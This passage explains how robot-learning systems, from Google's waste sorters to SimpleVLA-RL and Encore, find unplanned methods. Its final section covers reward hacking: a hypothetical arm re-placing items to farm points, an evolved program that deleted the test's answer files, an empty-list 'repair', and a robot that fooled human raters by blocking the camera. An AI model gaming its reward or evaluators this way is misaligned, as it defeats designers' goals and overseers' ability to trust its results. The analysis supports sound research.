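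Learning has also begun to replace the measurements that engineers select for the success model. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues worked with loose products such as bottles, books and soft toys, which vary more than parcels do. They first confirmed the earlier finding that a simple model using the engineers' measurements clearly beat large vision networks trained on general images. They then trained a network on 343,000 colour, depth and outline images of Amazon's piles and on the results of 275,000 picks. This network predicted success better than the simple model. The comparison used recorded picks from a system that engineers had programmed, so it shows better prediction but does not measure any improvement on the belt.

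### Trial and error with office waste

Google's waste-sorting robots were a much more ambitious use of learning, because they learned how to move as well as which object to pick. Herzog and colleagues ran a fleet of 23 robots and collected 9,527 hours of experience over two years. Most of the practice took place in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots sorted waste at 20 stations for four months and made about 540,000 attempts. Robots in three office buildings made another 32,500.

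For the final test, the researchers recreated nine difficult scenes from the offices, each with two to nine objects in the wrong bin. A robot had up to 20 attempts to sort a scene, and the researchers used each scene twice. The final policy sorted 84.35% of the misplaced objects.

The trained policy's 84.35% and the 20% success rate of the script that started the training measure different things. The script only had to lift an object of any kind, and its rate is per attempt. The trained policy had to find a misplaced object and move it to the correct bin, and its figure is the share of objects it had moved by the end of the session, so it could fail with an object several times and still sort it. The study did not include a fully programmed waste sorter, so although it shows that reinforcement learning can produce a useful sorting robot, it does not show that the robot is better than one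 engineers could have programmed.

The researchers also tested versions of the system with parts removed, a procedure called *ablation*.

| Version | Misplaced objects sorted |
|---|---|
| Full system | 84.35% |
| No memory of earlier moments | 69.57% |
| Practice in simulation only | 67.39% |
| No marks showing which objects are misplaced | 58.7% |
| Practice in simulation only, from a poor starting policy | 45.66% |

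The vision model that supplied the marks had learned from about 30,000 labelled images. Removing the marks lowered performance more than removing memory or real-world practice did. Much of the robot's success therefore depended on knowledge it had not gained through trial and error. When the robot practised only in simulation, starting with a poor policy lowered performance by almost 22 percentage points, which fits the earlier point that a learner needs some successes to build on.

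Memory helped partly because the reward depended on which bin an object came from, and the current picture might no longer show this once the robot was holding the object. The researchers reduced this problem for the version without memory by leaving out attempts where the robot had grasped a correctly placed object. That version still did much worse, so memory must have helped in other ways too.

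### What the waste sorters did unprompted

The trained robots sometimes did things that were not in their starting script, which was to move to a randomly chosen object, close the gripper, and lift it by 20 centimetres. They sometimes *regrasped* an object, meaning they lost it or let it go and then took hold of it again in a new way. In one recorded case, a robot sorted a plastic bottle after several regrasps. In another, a robot's arm hid a soda can in poor light. The robot raised its gripper, which brought the can back into view, and then picked it up.

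A policy that chooses a new movement about once a second can be expected to regrasp. If the bottle slips, the next picture shows an open or empty gripper near a bottle, and the best-rated movement from there may well be another grasp. The script contained no instruction to try again, so the robot learned to do so through practice. Herzog and colleagues describe regrasping as an emerging behaviour.

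The lifted gripper is harder to interpret. The script already included raising the gripper, but after a grasp, to pick up the object. Practice may have taught the robot that raising the gripper when no target is visible leads to more successful sorts. The robot may also have raised it for some other reason, and the can happened to reappear. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and don't report how often the behaviours occurred or how much they improved the results. We would learn more from a test that prevented the robot from raising its gripper before a grasp than from more video clips.

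### When the offices filled up

In the offices, the researchers measured how much the robots reduced *contamination*, the total weight of objects in the wrong bins. During two periods when the pandemic kept many people at home, the robots reduced it by 53% over 15 visits to waste stations and by 52% over 51 visits. In a third period, from May to August 2022, the offices were busier, and the reduction dropped to 39% over 277 visits.

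The 53% figure, given in the paper's introduction as an upper limit, is thus an average over very few visits. The 39% figure comes from much more data, collected in conditions closer to normal office life. Levine and Herzog's (2023) summary for general readers, *Robotic deep RL at scale*, gives the range as 40% to 50%, slightly narrower than in the paper's own table.

The drop probably came from a change in the waste, not from the move from the classroom to the offices. When the researchers set up one of their standard scenes in each of the three buildings, the robots sorted 93% of the objects, compared with 92.7% in the classroom. But people in the offices overfilled the bins, packed objects tightly together, spilled liquids, and threw away packaging too large for the gripper. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it is used in.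 These robots could not have sorted some of the objects with any procedure, learned or programmed.

### Package robots in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Figure trained its humanoid robots to imitate 8 hours of carefully selected demonstrations. This gave 40% higher throughput than training on about 50% more data, selected less carefully. Playing the learned movements back up to 50% faster also helped, but beyond that the movements became imprecise and people had to reset the system more often.

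A few months later, a larger network cut the average handling time from 4.31 to 4.05 seconds per package. Figure gives the larger network's accuracy only as "above 92%", compared with 94.4% for the smaller one, so it may have gained some of its speed by being less accurate. Memory helped, as it did with Google's robots, because without it the robot sometimes turned a package to a side it had already checked.

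Figure's newer F.03 model competed against a person on 17 May 2026, according to Imperatrice's *« C’est la dernière fois qu’un humain gagnera »* (2026). The task was to find the barcode, pick up the package and put it on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026) reports that the person, an intern at the company, handled 12,924 packages in ten hours and the robot 12,732, by the company's own counts. The intern therefore averaged 2.79 seconds per package and the robot 2.83, a difference of about 1.5%.

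The averages include the time the intern spent away from the belt. Soha's *Sinh viên đánh bại robot sau 10 tiếng thi phân loại* reports that he took a lunch break and the rest breaks that California law requires, while several robots took turns at the belt and left about once an hour to recharge. If his breaks came to an hour, he handled a package every 2.5 seconds while working. But he finished with blistered fingers and an almost numb arm, whereas the robots could carry on, and a warehouse manager may care more about output over a week than speed in a single shift.

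The comparison should cover errors as well as speed, but the reports of the contest give no comparable error counts. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* described a longer livestream by the company in which the robots handled about 50,000 packages in nearly 40 hours "with no reported failures". But Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the roboticist Ayanna Howard saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. The "failures" in TechRepublic's article are therefore presumably breakdowns rather than wrongly placed packages. Howard also pointed out that the robots were doing only a small part of the work involved in sorting packages at a real logistics centre.

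The 2026 robots were roughly a third faster than the previous year's 4.31 seconds, but the company had also changed the robot and the software, and the mix of packages may have been different. It is also uncertain whether the newer robot learned only by imitation. According to Noqta (2026), Figure says it trained the underlying controller on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and on practice in a large number of simulated environments. The published accounts don't make clear how much of the package handling came from each source. The contest compared a learned policy with a person and included no programmed robot, so it provides little evidence of how learning compares with engineers' rules.

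### Where written rules hold up

Written rules remain hard to beat when items are uniform and always arrive in the same position. If a machine presents identical cartons one at a time, the same grip works for every carton, so an engineer can find the best one once and fix it in the program. A learned score would rate every carton alike, so it could not improve the picking order. Li and colleagues note that some industrial robots depend on simplified settings like this, such as a single rigid object near the middle of the belt, and that simple rules may work well in ordinary scenes. They did not compare rules with learning under those conditions, so the case for rules here rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

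The benefit of learning also depends on scale. If the improvement in Amazon's fleet test held for 5 million picks a day, the learned score would prevent about 72,000 failures daily. At a site with 5,000 picks a day, it would prevent about 72, which may not justify building and maintaining the model. The smaller site would also struggle to collect enough training data, since at a failure rate of 6% it would need more than six months to record as many failures as Amazon used for training. The whole Robin fleet would need about five hours. A smaller training set might be enough, though. An older version of the model, trained on 230,000 picks, scored 0.725 on central picks, compared with 0.755 for the newer one.

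A new sorting line has no records from which a model can learn. Amazon could train its model because programmed arms had already handled a huge number of parcels, and Google's robots could begin practising because a script sometimes managed to lift something. In both cases the engineers' rules came first and produced the experience that the learned system needed. Amazon also kept conventional software for checking reach and collisions. Engineers can calculate the distance between the arm and the conveyor wall, so an arm gains little by learning it from collisions.

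## What unplanned methods have trained machines found?

Researchers can study unplanned methods most closely in a simulation or a laboratory, where they know exactly what they specified and can compare the machine's method with the one they intended. The simplest well-documented case is a simulated robot that collects empty cans.

### A trail of cans

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute invented a robot called Robby to teach students about evolutionary search. Robby moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares, about half of which hold a can, and has 200 actions to collect the cans. It can see only its own square and the four next to it, and it has no memory. It gains 10 points for picking up a can, loses 1 for reaching for a can that isn't there, and loses 5 for hitting a wall. A perfect score is about 500.

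Mitchell wrote a strategy by hand for Robby, a can-collecting robot. If there was a can in Robby's square, it picked the can up. Otherwise it moved to a neighbouring square that had a can, or in a random direction if none did. She then had a computer evolve strategies, starting from random ones. Each strategy was a table with one action for every view Robby could have. The view covered five squares, each of which could be empty, hold a can or be a wall, so each table had 3⁵ = 243 entries.

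Mitchell follows one run in a lecture for Complexity Explorer, the institute's site for online courses. The best strategy of the first generation averaged −81, largely because Robby repeatedly walked into a wall. By generation 10 the best score was 0, which Robby achieved by standing still. The best strategy reached 240 by generation 200 and averaged 492 by generation 1,000. Her book *Complexity: A Guided Tour* (2009) gives an average of 346 for her own strategy and 483 for an evolved one.

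To find out why she had lost, Mitchell watched both strategies in many layouts. In one, Robby stands on a can and has another can on either side. Her strategy picks up the middle can, moves west and picks up the can there. The eastern can is now two squares away and out of sight, so Robby may never return to it. The evolved strategy leaves the middle can, moves west and picks up the western can first. Robby then sees the middle can, goes back for it, and from there sees the eastern one. Mitchell describes the cans as a kind of external memory.

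With this trick, Robby collects all three cans in three moves and three pick-ups, the same six actions that a robot with a perfect memory would need if it took the middle can first. Around generation 200, Robby was already walking past cans, which mostly wasted time. The trick developed as later generations kept this habit only where it helped.

The trail accounts for only part of the improvement, because the evolved strategy also sweeps the grid more systematically. Mitchell doesn't separate the two effects. Her own strategy was a three-line teaching example, and a determined programmer could probably have achieved much of the same improvement by hand. Still, the trail surprised her even though she had designed every detail of Robby's world.

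### Robot arms in 2018

In *QT-Opt* (2018), Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues trained real robot arms on about 580,000 attempts to grasp objects from a bin. The arm chose small gripper movements, when to open or close the gripper, and when to end the attempt. It earned a point if it was holding an object at the end and lost a small fraction of a point for each step. The researchers did not specify what the arm should do before a grasp or after a failed one.

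The trained arms pushed tightly packed blocks apart before grasping one and tried again when an object slipped, as Google's waste sorters later did. They succeeded in 96% of grasps on unfamiliar objects, compared with 78% for an earlier learned system. But the two systems differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much pushing or retrying contributed.

In the same year, Zeng and colleagues measured the value of pushing more directly by comparing their arm with one that could only grasp. When they repeated the comparison on a real robot, they expected the pushing arm to learn more slowly, since each push took the place of a practice grasp. It improved about as fast as the grasp-only arm at first and later overtook it.

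Engineers soon began to train robots deliberately to push objects in ways that made grasping easier, which had been partly a by-product of earlier training. In *Efficient learning of goal-oriented push-grasping synergy in clutter* (2021), researchers trained an arm's pushes directly on the estimated probability that a grasp would succeed. The arm, which had to retrieve a particular object, succeeded in 90.2% of its grasps and needed an average of 2.77 movements. An arm that could only grasp improved fastest at the start of training but finished with the worst average.

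### Shown how to grasp, it learned to push

More recent work often starts with imitation and then adds trial and error, so we can compare what the robot was shown with what it ended up doing. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For one set of simulated tasks, they trained it to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of each task and then let it practise.

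In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After practice, the robot pushed the can to the pot without picking it up. It did the same in tasks where it had to place one object to the left or right of another. The researchers call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

They specified the goal with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The method was open, within the movements the robot could make. For each starting scene the model makes a group of eight attempts, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the others:

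advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes every movement in an attempt more or less likely accordingly. A rare success gets a stronger boost: if only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to 2.65. Because the calculation uses only success or failure, a push that leaves the can beside the pot counts as much as a grasp that does so. When all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, and the algorithm discards the group.

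The paper doesn't explain where the first push came from, but the push may have started as a failed grasp. A gripper that closes too early or too far to one side will shove the can, sometimes into the right place.

The researchers did not plan the push, but they had deliberately made departures from the demonstrations more likely. They made the model select movements more randomly and loosened a limit on how far one update can raise the probability of an unusual movement. They also dropped a common penalty for departing from the policy learned by imitation. Discarding the uninformative groups, adding randomness and loosening the limit each raised the success rate on a set of long tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points.

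This freedom may have a drawback. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL did poorly at folding a shirt and that its training sometimes became unstable, which the paper attributes to the missing penalty. The researchers who made the comparison were promoting a rival method, but their explanation is reasonable.

Practice raised success on the can task from 28.1% to 61.2%. Much of this gain could have come from better grasping rather than from the push, because the same training raised success at lifting a pot from 10.1% to 64.1%, and pushing can't lift a pot. Li, Zuo and colleagues don't report how often the trained robot pushed, or how well it performed when it did.

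They also call the push more efficient than the demonstrated method, but give no times or step counts. A reward of 1 for any success does not favour quick successes. *PolicyTrim* (2026) identifies this weakness in this kind of training and tries to correct it with a separate reward for saving steps. Pushing may have become common simply because it failed less often than grasping.

We also don't know whether pushing works on a real table, where a can may tip over or catch on a rough surface. The researchers tested their method on two real robot arms, and average success across four tasks rose from 17.5% to 38.5%. Those tasks included stacking bowls and ringing a bell, but not any of the tasks in which the robot had learned to push.

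The robot also needed the demonstrations that it later departed from. An earlier version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), compares models trained on different numbers of demonstrations across five tasks, including the can task. A model with no demonstrations of these tasks never succeeded, before or after practice. Practice raised average success from 7.3% to 25.4% with 100 demonstrations per task, and from 28.2% to 50.4% with 1,000.

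### A second attempt that the script never makes

Baloo, a soft-bodied robot, learned from a short script rather than from demonstrations. It is a torso with two air-driven arms, and it lifts large boxes by hugging them. In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025) wrote the script around two arm positions, one for reaching and one for gripping, which they had found in a few minutes of experimenting. The script lowers the torso, closes the arms and lifts. It does not use the box's position and makes only one attempt.

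The policy earned 10 points for raising the box by half a metre and lost 2 for tipping it over. At each step it also earned up to 0.1 points for actions similar to the script's. The researchers let training determine how closely the policy followed the script and how it responded when the box moved.

When the researchers knocked a box out of the real Baloo robot's grip and pushed it away, the robot opened its arms, approached the box and lifted it again. A narrow box sometimes slipped because the arms jammed against each other, and the robot then kept dropping the box and starting over until it landed in a better position. As with Google's waste sorters, Baloo probably tries again because its policy keeps receiving new readings and a dropped box looks much like the start of a new attempt.

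Johnson and colleagues ran the script and the learned policy on the same 1,000 simulated boxes. They then repeated the test while pressing down on each box with a force of 100 newtons, one second on and one second off.

| | Lifted | Slipped | Tipped over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 931 | 50 | 19 |
| Learned policy | 941 | 34 | 25 |
| Script, box disturbed | 822 | 112 | 66 |
| Learned policy, box disturbed | 850 | 50 | 100 |

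The improvement is real but small, and it has a drawback. With the disturbance, the learned policy let far fewer boxes slip than the script did, but it tipped over 50% more. In 48 cases, a box that slipped under the script tipped over under the policy, often after a violent correction. Baloo's ability to react lets it try again, but it also lets it overreact.

The test doesn't measure how much the second attempts help, because it counts only final outcomes and the disturbance was a downward push, not a knock that sent the box across the floor. The script was also easy to improve. An engineer could have added "if the box isn't rising, open the arms and start again", and we don't know how well that version would have done. The learned policy lifted the box in 22 of 25 trials on the real robot, but the researchers report no real-robot trials of the script.

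Regrasping can also appear without any reinforcement learning on the task. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a robot whose training included 100 pick-and-place demonstrations reopened its gripper and tried again when a grasp failed. Two other models, π0 and π0.5, did not do this in the same experiments. The paper notes that robot recordings rarely contain deliberate demonstrations of repeated grasping. But some recordings, such as Figure's, do include recoveries, so the behaviour may have been in the data even if nobody set out to teach it. VLA-JEPA was worse than π0.5 at following instructions and often grasped the wrong object.

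### Grips for hands that aren't human

Human hands are poor models for a robot hand with two fingers, or with five very thick ones. In *UniBYD*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained simulated robot hands to copy recordings of human hands. As a hand became more successful, the training gradually reduced the reward for copying and increased a bonus for completing the task.

The designers still specified how the object should move, but not how the hand should grip it. An attempt counted as successful only if the object stayed within 3 centimetres and 30 degrees of its target path at every moment. In the recordings, a person holds a mug with three fingers through the handle. The robot's fingers were too wide for this, and it dropped the mug when a competing method copied the human grip. The hand trained with UniBYD put two fingers through the handle, pinched it with the thumb and index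 finger, and braced the mug with the little finger. A three-fingered hand learned to hold a flask with two fingers and support the bottom with the third.

Tian and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately. In the table, "extra guidance" means that early in training the computer mixed the recorded movements into the robot's own and applied a force to keep the object near its path. The full system combines this guidance with the bonus and further adjustments to training.

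| Robot hand | Copying only | Copying with extra guidance | Copying with a bonus for success | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fingers | 24.9% | 67.1% | 56.2% | 78.1% |
| Three fingers | 19.6% | 51.1% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| Five fingers | 13.6% | 55.1% | 63.2% | 85.7% |
| Two five-fingered hands | 33.5% | 43.3% | 47.0% | 57.7% |

The bonus alone raised success by an average of 35.0 points, which is good evidence that being free to depart from the human grip helps. But the extra guidance alone raised it by 31.3 points, so many failures came from copying badly rather than from copying the wrong thing. For the two-fingered gripper, the guidance raised success more than the bonus did. On real robots, the two-, three- and five-fingered hands succeeded in 26, 32 and 35 of 50 trials.

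### Learning from the robot's own work

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has applied a similar combination to longer jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, using a method called Recap that it described in November 2025. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then works by itself with an operator ready to take over if something goes wrong. A second network learns to estimate how well an attempt is going, and further training favours the movements that improve this estimate.

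The company reported that on some of its hardest tasks the robots more than doubled the work they completed in a given time and made roughly half as many mistakes. These measurements are useful because they cover whole jobs on real machines, but they are little evidence of invention. When an operator steps in to rescue an attempt, the robot can learn the rescue, and an observer who later sees the robot recover cannot easily tell whether it learned the move from a person or found it through practice.

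### When the new method is a program

All the robots so far store what they learned as numbers in a network, except Robby, which uses a table. In *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the procedure as a program instead. The agent received a sentence describing the task, up to three recorded demonstrations, and a fixed set of commands for taking pictures, locating objects, moving the arm and setting the gripper's width. It wrote a program, tried it in simulation from up to 15 starting positions, revised it, and froze it for a test from 50 new positions.

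The agent never received the benchmark's record of whether an attempt had succeeded, so its programs had to check their own work with the camera and the gripper's sensors. On one set of tasks, removing these checks cut successes from 440 out of 450 to 117.

Across 60 altered versions of standard tasks, programs that the agent wrote with demonstrations succeeded in 96.3% of 3,000 trials, compared with 89.3% for ASPIRE, an earlier system using the same language model. Programs it wrote without demonstrations still succeeded 94.9% of the time, so the agent could work out most of what it needed by trial and error.

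In one task, the robot had to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. Without demonstrations, the agent wrote 33 versions of its program, trying tilted pinches, a hook from below, and closed jaws pressed on top of the handle. It concluded that the robot could not open the drawer with the commands available. When given demonstrations of a person opening a different drawer by pushing down on the handle while pulling outwards, the agent wrote a program that rests the robot's open fingertips on the handle and drags it outwards. This program succeeded in all 50 trials, while the one written without demonstrations failed in all 50.

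In the other task, the robot had to put a plate on top of the cabinet, and the demonstrations seem to have hurt. The agent with them stopped after 11 versions, and its program never succeeded. The agent without them kept searching for 23 versions and found a grip that lifts the plate along an arc, which worked 50 times out of 50. This is the paper's clearest case of an unplanned method, and the agent found it because it had no example to follow.

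However, search cannot supply a missing goal. In ten tasks from another benchmark, many with vague instructions, the agent's programs succeeded in 95 of 450 trials with three demonstrations and in none without them. When asked to build a tower without demonstrations, the agent could handle the blocks but, as it noted, had no way to discover which tower the testers wanted.

An engineer can read Encore's drawer program and see that it tilts the gripper 20 degrees below horizontal and pulls again if the drawer has moved less than 12 centimetres. Nobody can find a pushcut by reading a neural network in this way. But the evidence that the drawer program works still comes from trials.

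### One instruction fewer

DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to write short programs that put small lists of numbers in order. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it built each program one processor instruction at a time. The researchers specified the available instructions and rewarded correct and fast programs, but did not specify the sequence of instructions.

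AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version the researchers used for comparison. If the numbers are A, B and C, the program first compares B and C and swaps them if necessary, so that B is no larger than C. It then puts the smallest of the three in first place. The human version does this by working out the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's version works out only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same result because B is no larger than C. This saves an instruction that copies a value from one place in the processor to another.

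A reader can check this step by going through every possible order.

| A, B, C at the start | After comparing B and C | Smaller of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1 |

Six rows cover every list of three different numbers, because the program only compares and copies. The list 40, 7, 300 goes through the same steps as 2, 1, 3. If some of the numbers may be equal, there are 13 patterns to test instead of six. A computer can check whether the program is correct by running it on all 13, which takes an instant.

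DeepMind reported that its new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The gain is much smaller for long lists because much of the work in sorting them is something other than sorting short pieces. Programmers added the routines to a widely used C++ library, where even a small gain is useful because sorting is so common.

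A box can stand at any angle and have its weight anywhere inside, so engineers can test only a sample of the possible cases. The drawer program succeeded in all 50 of its trials, but its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, since a method that fails that often has about a 5% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Baloo's 22 successes in 25 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 69% to 97%. These ranges apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

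### Which surprises get reported

Researchers watch many recordings and pick out the behaviours that look clever, so the published cases are not a random sample of what trained machines do. A useless new habit gets no name and usually no picture, and may appear only as a slightly lower success rate. Johnson and colleagues are unusual in reporting Baloo's violent corrections in as much detail as its second attempts.

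Designers can unintentionally make a "new" move likely, even when it isn't on the robot's list of actions. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, the robot learned to put a drawer into a cabinet by flipping it over and pushing it in, without firmly grasping it. In another task, it picked up a table leg and pressed it against the table to get a better grip before screwing it in. No reward or demonstration described these moves. But the researchers had started many of the practice runs with the gripper right beside the object, sometimes already closed, and a closed gripper next to a drawer can do little except push.

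The results still have value despite this, because Yin and colleagues also started many runs with the object firmly in the gripper, and the trained robot didn't use that for the drawer. But it does mean that "nobody programmed this" covers a wide range of cases. At one end, a robot puts a supplied action to its obvious use. Robby's trail is much nearer the other end, because the only relevant thing Mitchell supplied was the option of walking past a can.

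Researchers can find out what a new move contributes by removing it, as Zeng and colleagues did with pushing. This would be easy with Robby, because they could change the few table entries that leave a can behind and run the strategy again. A robot that selects small movements has no such entries to change. For pushcut, researchers could instead change the simulator so that the can moves only when the gripper is holding it, retrain the model, and see how much of the rise from 28.1% to 61.2% remains.

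## When is a new method an improvement, and when does it only exploit the score?

A robot that pushes a can to a pot instead of carrying it still gets the can beside the pot, as the designers wanted. But the same kind of training can also find a method that raises the reward without completing the task. This is called *reward hacking* or specification gaming, and a small change to the push-then-grasp arm is enough to produce it.

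### A point for every placement

Suppose the arm earns a point each time it places an item in the correct bin, and training favours whatever earns the most points in an hour. As before, the arm takes 5.03 seconds on average to push an item free and grasp it, and 3.16 seconds to grasp an item that already lies free. To keep the arithmetic simple, carrying and releasing take no time. Like the original example, this is a calculation with invented numbers, and nobody has run it as an experiment.

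The arm sorts its first item and earns a point. Later, while exploring, it grasps the same item, which lies by itself in its bin. It lifts the item, puts it back, and earns another point after 3.16 seconds. Sorting the next item from the pile would have taken 5.03 seconds. An arm trained this way therefore stops sorting. In an hour it collects about 1,140 points with a single item, whereas an arm that keeps sorting earns 715 points for 715 items. Realistic carrying times would widen the gap, because an item already in its bin has no distance to travel.

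The learning algorithm credits lifting an item out of its bin with the reward that follows, just as it credited the push. It receives no information about which of the two methods the designers would approve of.

Herzog and colleagues foresaw this problem when they designed the reward for Google's waste sorters. A robot earned a point only if it picked up a misplaced object, moved it to the correct bin and ended the episode. The gripper then opened, and people judged from the images whether the robot had sorted an object. The researchers note that the robot therefore couldn't "cheat" by picking up a correctly sorted object and putting it back.

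### Testing the repair

Under the same rule, the example arm would earn a point only for placing an item that was not already in its correct bin. Picking up a sorted item and putting it back in the same bin would earn nothing. However, the arm could still move a sorted item to a wrong bin for no reward, then move it back for a point. This takes two grasps, or 6.32 seconds.

| Procedure | Points per hour, any correct placement | Points per hour, only items from the wrong place | Items sorted per hour |
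|---|---|---|---|
| Push an item free, grasp it, sort it | 715 | 715 | 715 |
| Take out a sorted item and put it back | 1,140 | 0 | 0 |
| Move a sorted item to a wrong bin and back | 570 | 570 | 0 |

While the pile contains ordinary items, the arm scores more by sorting them. Once the pile is gone, the arm starts misplacing items so it can sort them again, which scores 570 points an hour. It may start sooner. If one awkward item takes ten seconds to sort, repeating this loop scores points faster, so the arm will never sort that item.

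Ending each episode after one placement, right or wrong, removes the incentive to misplace an item in order to reach an easier one. A misplaced item earns a reward of 0. The next episode may begin with an easy item, but the learner adds up rewards only within an episode, so it doesn't credit the misplacement with any later reward. Google's episodes were similar in that the robot could earn at most one point in each. Some training methods apply the same idea more generally by limiting how far back a reward can be credited to earlier actions.

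This protection is easy to undo by accident. An evolutionary search that ranks policies by points over a whole shift would count both halves of the loop and keep it. An engineer who compared two versions of the software by points per shift would do the same.

Designers could instead deduct a point whenever an item leaves its correct bin, so that any loop of removing and replacing items adds up to zero. This works only if the cameras detect every removal. If they miss one in ten, simply taking an item out and putting it back earns a point every 31.6 seconds on average, so once the pile is gone the robot again scores more by doing this than by stopping.

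### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish a *proxy reward*, which the system is trained to increase, from the *true reward*, which measures what the designers want. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

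A change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. For example, switching from the sorting arm (π) to the re-placing arm (π′) raises the proxy from 715 to 1,140 but reduces the number of items sorted from 715 to 1.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is not hackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no choice of rooms that scores higher than another is worth less to the owner.

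That second result assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, so its proxy and true rewards are both 0.5 a day. Another cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day, for a proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4. The first policy has the higher score but is much worse for the owner.

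Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the policies under consideration include every degree of randomness, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Ruling out policies with a low proxy reward doesn't help, and neither does ruling out very random ones. But for any finite list of policies, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward, gives some policies different rewards, and is safe from hacking.

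The theorem is about which policies exist, and it doesn't show that training will find the bad ones. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also doesn't depend on how much true reward is lost, so a proxy that misranks two almost equally good policies counts as hackable. They call the definition arguably too strict. But they cite experiments in which the true reward at first rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, so good results early in training are little reassurance.

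A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), requires actual harm. A policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than some base policy, such as the one the designers started from. If the base policy is the simple rule "grasp, and if that fails, grasp again", which sorts 600 items an hour, the re-placing arm is clearly hacking. An arm that sorts 650 items an hour and spends the remaining time re-placing them is not hacking, even though it could sort 715. This definition is closer to what a warehouse manager would complain about, but the result depends on the choice of base policy.

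### An empty list and a forced gripper

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In one, researchers used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, on a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers. They scored each repair by whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

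In other experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, so the test had no answers to compare outputs with and gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

These cases are easy to classify, because anyone who wanted a sorted list would reject an empty one. Another case from the collection is harder to classify. Ecarlat and colleagues used evolutionary search to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. The search found a fast sweep that drove the closed gripper against the box in just the right way to force the gripper's fingers open and make them grip the box. The arm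 could then move the box to a broad range of positions.

Whether this was a fault or a discovery depends on what the experimenters wanted. The box did reach those positions, so the score was accurate, unlike the perfect score for the empty list, but the search had got round a restriction that the experimenters imposed separately. If they wanted to know what an arm with a jammed gripper can still do, the sweep is a discovery and possibly a useful one. If they wanted to study pushing on its own, or to spare a damaged part, the sweep defeats that purpose, and repeating it might break the fingers.

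Lehman and colleagues classify the gripper as "unintended debugging", along with searches that exploited software bugs, but they list a very similar case among the legitimate solutions. Researchers evolved ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground for different percentages of the time, and they assumed that 0% was impossible. The robot turned over and walked on its elbows. Whether either robot's method was an improvement depends on why the researchers set the restriction, which a video of the robot can't show.

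### When the reward is learned too

Some goals are hard to write as a formula, so designers train a second network, a *reward model*, to supply the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They then adjusted the reward model to fit the answers, using the formula

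probability of preferring clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model gives to the two clips. If clip 1 is ahead by 2 points, for instance, the model predicts that a person will prefer it 88% of the time. The policy trains on these rewards while people continue to compare new clips.

A policy can exploit the people judging it as well as the model. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

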